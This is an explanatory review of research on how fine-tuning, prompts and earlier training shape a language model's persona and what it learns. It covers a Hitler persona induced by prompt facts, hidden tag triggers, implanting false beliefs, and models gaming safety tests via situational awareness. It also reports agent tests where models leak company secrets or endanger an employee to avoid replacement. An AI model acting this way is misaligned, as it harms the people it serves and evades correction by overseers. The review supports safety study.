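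Misalignment fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but not its content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code. These results are hard to explain if fine-tuning simply switches the model to a single evil persona that answers every question.

### Can a prompt have the same effect?

*Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, by Afonin and colleagues, reports that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned. Some researchers have held that bad examples have this effect in fine-tuning but not in a prompt, which now looks wrong as a general claim. The same researchers have also reported that some forms of subliminal learning occur in fine-tuning but not in a prompt. In subliminal learning, number sequences generated by one model transfer its behaviour to another through fine-tuning, as Mukherjee,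 Goel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*.

In early 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues in the MATS research programme changed a model's character with harmless biographical facts. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers that fitted Adolf Hitler but didn't name him, for example that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. They then asked the model for its name, birthplace and other personal details. With about six facts in the prompt, half of its answers matched Hitler, and with about ten it mostly answered as him.

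The change spread to unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On five of these, its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, as judged by another model. The score fell less on a wider set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74, because Hitler's character had little to do with many of them. GPT-4.1 also adopted the identity, but its alignment fell less.

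A prompt full of first-person answers may look like a request to play a part. In early follow-up work, the model sometimes showed awareness that it was imitating someone. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model would act on Hitler's views in a real task.

Berczi and colleagues also confined the persona to certain prompts. They placed tags around the Hitler facts and mixed in an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered as Hitler when a question had the tags and more like the assistant when it didn't. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. Fine-tuning can create the same kind of hidden trigger, but here the trigger was in text that a developer could read and delete.

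Prompts containing examples from three other datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and names of birds, produced almost no shift in persona, even with 90 examples. Earlier researchers had produced broad changes by fine-tuning on these datasets. Berczi and colleagues think a prompt can shift the persona only if it points to a coherent character that was well represented in pretraining. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a prompt only selects among possibilities learned in training.

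Prompting and fine-tuning can also produce different patterns of harm. Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models prompted with either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. All three methods increased harmful answers. After fine-tuning, harm was greatest on prompts close to the training data, and its correlation with distance from that data averaged −0.75. The average correlation was −0.08 for the instruction to be evil and +0.43 for the eight examples, with large differences between models.

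The eight examples in that comparison were answers to broad questions about subjects such as power and human nature, while the fine-tuning data was insecure code. The comparison therefore shows that making a model evil through a prompt isn't the same as emergent misalignment, but it doesn't test whether narrow bad examples in a prompt make a model misbehave more broadly.

### One scale for training and prompts

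Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and prompts add evidence for a persona on the same scale:

log-odds = prior + fine-tuning shift + context shift

The odds are the probability that the model adopts the persona divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior is the log-odds that pretraining and any later standard training have left. If L is the total, the probability of the persona is

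p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

This explains how a few facts can cause a sudden change. Suppose the prior log-odds of the persona are −6 and each fact adds 1. The probability of the persona is then about 5% after three facts, 50% after six and 95% after nine. Most of the change in behaviour happens between the third and ninth facts, even though every fact adds the same amount of evidence.

The context part of the formula comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which reports similar S-shaped curves in Llama 3.1 8B. In that paper, evidence grows with the number of examples N as N^(1−α), so later examples usually count for less than earlier ones. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's activations as it runs, shifted the curves, as expected if steering adds its own amount to the log-odds.

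Berczi and colleagues tested whether a prompt could undo fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler for five epochs, or passes through the data, and put answers from an ordinary assistant in its prompt as contrary evidence. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two epochs, when the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, but only 14% after five epochs, when it did so 99% of the time.

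The formula predicts a weaker effect after more training, even if the model remains equally sensitive to its prompt. On the log-odds scale, 71% is about 0.9 and 99% is about 4.6. If the contrary evidence subtracted 3 in each case, the probability would fall from 71% to 11% after two epochs, but only from 99% to 83% after five. (These are probabilities of the persona, so they aren't directly comparable with the alignment figures.)

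Berczi and colleagues go further, suggesting that enough fine-tuning makes the persona so fixed that context can no longer shift it. Adding more contrary evidence to the context could help settle this. If the formula is right, enough contrary evidence should bring the assistant back, unless each further example adds too little. The formula is still a proposal, because the researchers had not yet fitted one curve to different amounts of fine-tuning and context together.

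A simple sum does not explain some of their results. At the early checkpoints, four or eight contrary answers made the Hitler persona more likely, perhaps because their question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when a prompt contained certain tags. Contrary evidence with the tags reduced Hitler answers from 60% to 0%, but the same kind of evidence without the tags raised the figure to 72%. The researchers explain this with separate log-odds for tagged and untagged prompts. Someone trying to correct a model with a hidden trigger can therefore strengthen the unwanted behavior by providing contrary evidence without the trigger.

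In one experiment, instructions in the prompt also changed trained behaviour substantially without fully overriding it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100% when the prompt contained no special instructions. Instructing the fine-tuned model to refuse lowered the rate to 26.2%. Instructing the original model to accept harmful requests raised its rate from 0% to 76.1%.

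### Forecasting what fine-tuning will do

Fine-tuning on a set of examples may change a model's behaviour even if the same examples have no effect in a prompt. A developer who quickly tests for such changes beforehand, by putting some of the examples in a prompt and asking the model questions on other subjects, may therefore miss them. The cities, dishes and birds, for example, affected persona in fine-tuning but had almost no effect on it in a prompt.

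Researchers have tried to improve the forecast by training a model to make it. They fine-tuned copies of a model on many narrow datasets and recorded how each copy answered questions on other subjects. They then trained the original model to give the same answers as each copy when its prompt contained only a few of that copy's training examples. This is a form of meta-learning in which the outer loop trains the model to reproduce the effects of gradient updates from context.

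The main test used slightly harmful advice on 100 subjects, such as careers and finance. The researchers trained the predictor on half of the subjects and tested it on the other half. A predictor with 4 billion weights forecast how harmful the fine-tuned copies' answers would be better than ordinary prompting did, and better than baselines that ignored either the subject the copy had trained on or the subject of the question. A predictor with 0.5 billion weights did worse than those baselines.

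A predictor with 14 billion weights also did well on harmless preferences, but people could have foreseen many of the results, such as a link between wanting to be an artist and dealing with stress through creative activities. The researchers wanted to test the method on changes people can't foresee, but couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion weights. A predictor that works only where a person could guess the answer would save effort but miss the surprises that matter most for safety.

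The predictor also failed on an example unlike its training data. Fine-tuning a model to give the old German names, such as Danzig, of places now in Poland led it to name Poland as the country suffering most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. The predictor answered Belgium and Montenegro instead.

Models can also forecast the course of a training run from a written description. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), researchers gave two models the early part of a fine-tuning run's loss curve, with or without full details of the run. The details slightly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts but made Claude Opus 5's worse. On runs that passed through the data several times, Claude Opus 5 predicted heavy memorisation and typically forecast a fall in loss 2.7 times as large as the actual one. Loss is easier to define than character, so skill at this task wouldn't show that a model can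 foresee emergent misalignment.

Before training begins, measurements inside the original model can partly predict how harmful its answers will be afterward. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.73 between harmfulness and one such measurement, the distance between test and training prompts. That figure overstates how well distance would predict answers to a single prompt, because they averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the original model's activations explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores for individual questions.

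The prompt used during training also affects how far a behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models on behaviours such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, using 15 system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a user's question. They measured how far each prompt moved the original model's activations from those of its default persona. The farther a prompt moved the activations, the more a behaviour learned under it tended to stay confined to that prompt instead of spreading to others. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

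A developer can make a better forecast after fine-tuning by testing the model on the subject it trained on. Mukherjee and colleagues found that this rate of bad behaviour predicts the rate on another subject. If p_in is the rate on the training subject and p_out the rate on the other one, the relationship is approximately

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + b Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and about 98% becomes 2. The intercept a and the slope b depend on the pair of subjects. If a were −1 and b were 0.5, a rate of 50% on the training subject would imply about 16% on the other, and 98% would imply about 50%.

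For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted the results from five models well. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or training time mostly moved a model along the line, so gentler training reduced harm elsewhere mainly by teaching the intended behaviour less well. Updating only the last three layers changed the line for unsafe advice. For the spread from bad medical advice to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37 with updates to the last three layers and 0.63 with updates to the first three. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, which spread to other subjects almost completely.

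To test the method on a new model, Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out, fitted each line to the others, and used it to predict the missing model's results. The typical prediction explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. Some models departed from the shared line. When the effect of training on dangerous sports advice spread to medical questions, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer working with a new model would therefore need to check its behaviour on some other subjects directly before relying on a line fitted to older models.

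## How fine-tuning can change what later fine-tuning teaches

The same fine-tuning data can teach two models different things, as it did in the experiment with ship dispatchers. MAML and Reptile are designed to change how a model learns from later training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the Cleopatra example, found that fine-tuning without a meta-learning objective can do this too. They call this implicit meta-learning. In work first released in 2023 and published in 2024, they fine-tuned a model on statements from a reliable and an unreliable source. In later training, the model learned more from new statements that appeared to come from the reliable source, although this did not lower its training loss.

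### Two tags and two stages

Some text is more useful than other text for predicting the rest of the training data. A Wikipedia article usually agrees with other pages on its subject, while a post on the anonymous message board 4chan often doesn't. The researchers studied this using random six-character strings, called tags, to represent sources that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data.

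Their data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each person's gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. In the questions, random aliases replaced the names. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is Cleopatra's alias. Definitions and questions were separate training documents, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

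In stage one, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions together with questions and answers. One tag marked definitions that always agreed with the answers, and the other marked definitions that never did. For example, a definition with the second tag said that abc was Socrates, but the answers placed abc in the UK.

In stage two, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people. The researchers then asked it questions about these aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition. The new definitions were therefore equally useful for answering correctly whichever tag they had, and the tags differed only in how they had been used in stage one.

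The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, each with newly drawn aliases, tags and groups of people. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to complete them equally well, but those with the reliable tag had more effect on its answers to other questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that a model internalises a statement when it answers related questions as if the statement were true.

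The model also internalised definitions with the unreliable tag to some extent. In stage one, these definitions slightly lowered its accuracy on held-out questions compared with no definition, even though the training answers contradicted them.

In a more direct test, the researchers asked the model "What is the name of xyz?" Accuracy was lower overall, but the gap between the two tags was larger. Some stage-two definitions had a third tag that the model hadn't seen before, and it did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this. The result makes it hard to argue that stage one taught the model to learn unusually well from definitions with the reliable tag. On this test, stage one may instead have made the model learn less from definitions with either familiar tag, and least from those with the unreliable one. When the researchers trained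 the model on the data from both stages at once, it did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the unfamiliar one.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

The effect depended on how well the tag predicted whether a definition was true. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the model treated the two tags alike, and the gap grew as the tags became more informative. When 95% of definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false, the tag mattered more than the evidence about a particular alias. The model internalised the few false definitions with the reliable tag more than the few true ones with the unreliable tag. When it answered new questions about the falsely defined aliases with the reliable tag, it followed the definitions more than the question-answer pairs about those aliases in its training data.

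The effect also depended on word order. On the direct test, it appeared only when the name came last in the definition. Models did very poorly when the alias followed the name, as the reversal curse would predict. Putting the tag last, after the alias and the name, removed the effect on the direct test and weakened it on the ordinary questions. This is probably because the model reads from left to right, so it has to predict the name before it reaches the tag.

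Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. This may be partly because larger models have learned more facts, not because they learn in a better way. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't identify his definition as false. Larger batches, meaning more examples per weight update, weakened the effect, and it practically disappeared with about 16,000 examples per update, which is nearly the whole dataset. But accuracy on everything else also fell, so the larger batches may simply have made the model learn less.

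The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in the larger GPT-Neo models and with a second dataset about films, books and other works. The researchers report a replication in T5-3B, which processes the question and the answer in separate parts of the network, but the detailed results are unclear. One of the two-stage tests on T5-3B showed no visible effect.

Implicit meta-learning can occur without pretraining on text. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on a puzzle in which each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99. Each question listed eight numbers and asked whether the alias's number was among them. The effect was weak but statistically significant over 50 runs. With more than the usual 12 training questions per alias, the network could reach 99% accuracy, and definitions then stopped making a difference in either stage. Implicit meta-learning may therefore need definitions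 that add something the model can't easily learn from the questions.

A version with images used a convolutional network, an older design for vision. A grid of handwritten digits served as the alias, a grid of labels as its meaning, and a row of black and white squares as the tag. With at least 50 aliases and their meanings, the network did much better on the aliases it had learned under the reliable pattern. This experiment mixed all the data in a single stage, so it separates a change in learning from interactions between the two sets of data less cleanly than the main experiment does.

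### Gradient alignment

Gradient alignment, which Nichol and colleagues used to explain Reptile, may also explain implicit meta-learning. Let g_A be the gradient for example A and g_B the gradient for example B. After a small step of size η on A, the loss on B changes by about

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the products. A positive sum means the gradients are aligned, and a negative sum means learning A makes the model worse on B.

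Take a network with only two weights and a step size of 0.1. Suppose the gradient for a question about some alias is (1, 2). With the reliable tag, the gradient for the alias's definition is (2, 1), and with the unreliable tag it is (2, −1). The effects on the question are then

- Reliable tag: 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, so the loss on the question falls by about 0.4.
- Unreliable tag: 2×1 + (−1)×2 = 0, so the loss on the question stays about the same.

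The step also lowers the loss on the definition by 0.1 times the dot product of the definition's gradient with itself, which is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in both cases. So someone who watched only the training loss in stage two would see no difference between the tags.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that stage one moves the weights to a point where the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag align with those of the related questions. They tested this on the stage-two aliases before the model had trained on any of them. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. The similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, which is consistent with their hypothesis.

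This evidence places the difference in the updates, but it comes close to restating the result. If small steps on definitions improve the answers to questions, the gradients for the two must be aligned at some point during training. It is harder to explain why stage one would align them.

The researchers' suggestion draws on 2021 work by Smith and others on stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. This method tends to favour weights at which different batches give similar gradients, and the tendency is weaker with larger batches. Aligning the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions raises training loss only slightly, but doing the same for unreliable definitions would do more harm because the training answers contradict them. The results of the batch-size experiment fit this explanation, except for the general drop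 in accuracy.

Another measurement fits less well. The theory concerns the squared distance between gradients, which is

‖g_A − g_B‖² = ‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖² − 2(g_A · g_B)

For stage-two aliases, this distance was about the same for both tags or larger for the reliable one. The researchers think larger gradients for the reliable definitions outweighed the better alignment. They conclude that alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but they don't know whether the tendency of small-batch training causes it.

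### Selective retrieval and learned meanings

The difference might also arise when the model answers a question. In stage one, the model could store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, and learn to retrieve the reliable ones because they help with the training questions. It would then store new definitions near old ones with the same tag, and more readily retrieve those with the reliable tag. This explanation is compatible with gradient alignment, since it concerns how the weights store what the model has learned, and gradient alignment concerns how training produces those weights.

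To test this idea, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations as it read a question about an alias, to predict which tag had appeared in the alias's definition. When definitions used the standard order of tag, alias and name, the probes did no better than chance and couldn't detect whether the alias had a definition at all. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag. Because implicit meta-learning occurred with both orders, it probably doesn't depend on the model recovering the tag when it answers.

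Activations can also hold information about when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of aliases, one after another. Probes could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases the probes had not trained on. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining on an old set made its aliases look recent again. With extra fine-tuning, the model could report which stage an alias came from about 80% of the time. A model might therefore be able to treat recently changed facts differently from older ones, but the experiment doesn't show that any model does so unprompted.

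A simpler interpretation of the tag experiment is that the model learned what the tags mean. If one tag means "is" and the other "is not", stage two trained the model on statements such as "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe is not Curie", and its answers reflect that. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped stage one and used the actual words "is" and "is not", the model did better with "is" on direct questions about names. It did no better on questions about attributes such as where the person lived, although the main experiment had found an effect on those questions too. They also point out that knowing what a tag in a prompt means wouldn't by itself explain why the tag changes what the model learns from a gradient update. In a July 2024 summary, they wrote that they were "still not sure" how to explain the effect.

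### News sources and web addresses

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer effect of source reliability on a simpler task. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source, each of which matched one of the two. The researchers then asked what the other 20 chatbots did.

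When the unsourced descriptions always matched TechNews, the model gave the TechNews version for the other chatbots 98% of the time. It did so 92% of the time when three quarters of the unsourced descriptions matched and 60% when half did. The sources contradicted each other about the same chatbot, so the model had to favour one, whereas the tag experiment measured how much it learned from separate definitions. The test required only recall. When Berglund and colleagues instead asked the model to behave like the chatbot in the more reliable description, their early results were inconclusive.

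Source labels also affect pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models learned more from the same amount of data when each document's text began with its web address. Tests with hashed addresses, which are meaningless codes, indicated that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels brought no such gain in that study, but in *Beyond URLs* (2025), sufficiently fine-grained quality scores did speed up learning.

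These studies measure the speed of learning, not whether a model learns less from sources that are often wrong. If the labels mostly group documents, a model could benefit from them without estimating reliability. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that the labels lowered performance on some tasks because models became worse at inferring the hidden features of a text from a short context.

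### Earlier descriptions and later behaviour

Facts from earlier fine-tuning can also change which behaviour later training produces. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on descriptions of chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always replied in German. They then used reinforcement learning on a prompt that mentioned Pangolin and asked in English for a film review. The model received up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for replying in German.

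After 500 updates, the model replied in German 88% of the time and earned an average of about 9.2 points. A control model that had never trained on the Pangolin descriptions didn't learn to earn the German bonus, and its average stayed near 0.95 points. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that a model sometimes gives, and the descriptions presumably made German replies common enough to be reinforced. Afterwards, the first model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named other chatbots, so the second round of training had spread the behaviour beyond the description that introduced it.

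Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can do this without a name in the prompt to remind it. Abduction means inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn. In out-of-context abduction, the facts needed for the explanation are in the training data, not the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots, without any examples of their replies. Pangolin replied in German, Albatross gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words beginning with vowels.

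In the first test, the researchers put replies typical of one chatbot in the prompt and asked the model its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no replies in the prompt and at least 84% of the time with one or more German replies. It didn't identify the other two chatbots from their replies, and GPT-4o mini didn't identify any of the three.

In the second test, the researchers used the examples as training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words beginning with vowels. The model that had trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% such words after four rounds, while a control model took seven. The researchers found no significant difference with GPT-4o mini.

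It isn't clear that inference caused the faster learning. The model called itself Axolotl most often after the second round and less and less afterwards, but its advantage in behaviour appeared only from the fourth. Forgetting could explain the decline, as the researchers suggest. The control model also had no earlier fine-tuning, so the faster learning might have come from another effect of the descriptions, such as making the other model's replies shorter.

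Imran and colleagues suggest that implicit meta-learning is itself out-of-context abduction. They propose that the model infers from the stage-one answers that one source is reliable, because that best explains why the source's definitions fit those answers. Like the similar explanation in terms of learned meanings, this one doesn't explain how the inference would alter later weight updates.

### Training on statements marked false

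Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that a clear warning that a document is false often doesn't greatly reduce the document's effect on a model trained on it. This suggests that models don't learn in proportion to how reliable a text appears. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to accept false claims by training it on generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated each claim as true. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

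The researchers tested 24 claims of varying plausibility, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (rather than 350°F) and that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After training, the models applied most of the claims when writing code or making rough estimates on related subjects. They usually maintained the plausible claims even when told in a prompt that they had just been fine-tuned on something false.

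The researchers then added a notice to the top of every training document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified exactly which parts were false. Both versions made the model less likely to accept blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on whether it accepted more plausible ones. The model easily identified such a document as false when asked about it, so it could understand the notice but didn't use it to limit what it learned.

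One change did prevent the learning. The researchers trained the model on conversations whose system prompt listed the claims, labelled them false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer answered as if the claims were true. A similar instruction at the top of a document worked less well. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the updates changed how the model plays a role instead of how it normally answers questions, but they didn't look inside the network to check.

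With implicit meta-learning in mind, they also tested whether the credibility of sources mattered by rewriting the documents to cite real institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody. None of these changes made a noticeable difference. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced acceptance somewhat, though it also made the documents more generic. Direct statements of the claim and consistency between documents mattered much more.

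These results limit how far the tag experiment generalises, but they don't contradict it. The tags had a small effect, and the model internalised some false definitions anyway. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of mutually consistent text per claim, enough to outweigh a small difference between sources. Stage one of the tag experiment also gave the model thousands of examples in which a tag predicted whether a definition would help with other training text, whereas training on the marked documents never rewarded the model for using the notices. A closer test would first teach a model that documents with a certain notice contradict the rest of its training data, then check whether the notice keeps it from internalising new false claims.

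For now, developers can't rely on a warning label to stop a model from learning what a document states, even if the model can explain what the label means. In the tag experiment, even a tag that had always marked false definitions only reduced what the model learned, which gives little reason to think a label would stop it from learning plausible claims.

### Why the researchers are concerned

Krasheninnikov and colleagues are concerned partly because implicit meta-learning can occur without helping with the current training task. Stage two contained no questions, so favouring one tag didn't help there, and the loss was the same on both kinds of definition. A developer who monitors only the training loss would miss the change. Finding it would require asking the model questions that aren't in the training data and comparing its answers about matched statements from different sources.

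The same mechanism could help against misinformation if developers could teach a model which sources to learn from. But an attacker could exploit it, and a model could also learn to trust the wrong sources by accident, because conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings often support one another across many documents. The experiment with 95% reliable tags shows how a model could then believe a false statement because of its source's record, even when the training data contains specific evidence against it. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker would gain more by repeating a claim consistently than by imitating a respected source.

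Another concern is situational awareness, which Berglund and colleagues define as a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognise whether it is being tested or deployed. Pretraining data includes papers about how developers train and test models. A model that internalises reliable-looking text more strongly might learn these facts about itself well enough to act on them during a safety test. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this might justify removing some information from training data, such as how developers plan to evaluate and monitor models.

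Removing explicit statements of a fact from training data may not stop a model from learning it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". No training document identified the city, but the model could afterwards state that it was Paris and answer questions about its food. Results on their other tasks were unreliable. A commenter argued that training had only linked a new label to a concept the model already had, but a filter that removes only direct statements would not prevent that either. Treutlein and colleagues thought models were unlikely to make dangerous inferences of this kind yet, but they expected the ability to improve with size, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

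Implicit meta-learning could also make capabilities harder to forecast, because a model might learn more from a dataset than its training objective requires. The researchers' most speculative example concerns functional decision theory, which recommends that an agent cooperate with other agents that reason as it does. Next-token training rewards a model only for its current prediction, but a model that internalised this theory from philosophical texts might accept a worse prediction now to make later text easier for its future copies to predict. No experiment has shown a model doing this. Experiments have shown only a modest difference in how well models answer questions about people with invented names, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave testing the effect on the data that real language models train on to future work.

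## Training on explanatory documents before alignment training

Developers can also use earlier training to control what a model learns from later fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour, they can train it on documents that explain the reasons for that behaviour. The aim is to change which lesson the model draws when the examples are consistent with several, whereas in implicit meta-learning, earlier training changes how much a model learns from a statement.

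### Why examples leave the motive open

Some developers write a model spec, which describes how their model should behave (Anthropic calls its own a constitution), and then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow the spec. These conversations show what an assistant did, but several motives could have led to the same replies. For example, an assistant that refuses to leak a company's files might care about the people a leak would harm, or might only follow a narrow rule about files. Fine-tuning on the refusals doesn't settle what the model will do when the two motives would lead to different actions.

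Bayes' rule shows what such data can and can't do. For a learner choosing between motives A and B after examples x₁, x₂ and so on,

log [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | A) / P(xᵢ | B)]

An example that is equally likely under both motives adds log 1, or zero, to the log-odds, so even thousands of such examples don't change the odds set by earlier training. An example that is ten times as likely under B lowers the log-odds by about 2.3. Gradient descent doesn't have to follow this rule, but the rule suggests that documents could determine which motive the model learns when the examples are ambiguous, and that a few unambiguous examples could then reverse the result.

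### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, proposed a way to shift the starting odds. Their method, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, has four steps:

1. Write a spec that says how the model should behave and why.
2. Generate a large, varied set of synthetic documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train a pretrained model on these documents with no conversations.
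4. Fine-tune the model on conversations that follow the spec.

In a simple test, the researchers used chats in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a preference for affordable things or for American culture. The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on affordability documents then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

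Documents about American culture could also make a model more pro-American directly, without changing what it learns from the chats. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

interaction = T(both) − T(documents only) − T(cheese only) + T(neither)

where T is how often a model expresses the value. Suppose T is 50% with neither kind of training, 60% with the documents, 55% with the chats and 75% with both. Adding the separate effects would give 65%, so the interaction is 10 points.

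The interaction was clearly positive for six of the 12 combinations of model and value, marginal for one and indistinguishable from zero for five. In Llama, it was 16 points for pro-American values, but there was none for affordability. Three of the models were more pro-American after training on the documents alone than after training on both the documents and the chats. Baines and colleagues lacked some of the original data and ran each condition only once. Their results suggest that documents can change what models learn from fine-tuning, but that in small models much of the effect comes directly from the documents.

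### Fewer harmful actions by agents

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious problem, whether a model would leak company secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from messages that it may be replaced. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with a user, without the tools or long email threads used in the test.

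The comparison method was based on deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on answers that include written reasoning about the spec. Li and colleagues reported these rates of harmful action:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models. With the documents, they got 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, where the advantage over fine-tuning alone was only about 3 points.

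Training on the documents also reduced the need for written reasoning in the fine-tuning data. Models trained on the documents and then fine-tuned on answers without reasoning did better than models fine-tuned on answers with reasoning without first training on the documents. Li and colleagues suggest this could help developers keep a model's reasoning useful for monitoring, since they wouldn't have to train the reasoning directly.

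The documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach a given rate of harmful action. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many without reasoning, or a tenth as many with it. On Qwen3, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up at the largest volumes, up to 80,000 examples, but both methods then produced almost no harmful actions, so the test could not distinguish them. A developer with plenty of good examples might therefore gain little from the documents, although a harder test might still show a difference.

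### Do the explanations matter?

Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules to reach about the same length as the second. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this kind of reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

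Including reasons in the fine-tuning data also seems to help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a chance to misbehave but didn't. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

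However, some of the benefit of adding a reason may come from something other than its meaning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, which fine-tuned a small model to put its answers to maths questions in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence saying that the question was part of a larger set still raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

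### Documents about how AI systems behave

Ordinary pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI, including fiction about machines that deceive people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such descriptions affect a model's behaviour. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the training text about AI.

The researchers started with 2,671 questions that asked an AI assistant to choose between a safe action and a harmful one. For each, they generated thousands of articles, stories and other texts about AI systems in similar situations. These texts made up about 1% of the training data. A model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding texts about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, while adding texts about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Filtering out most discussion of AI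 helped less, lowering it to 31%.

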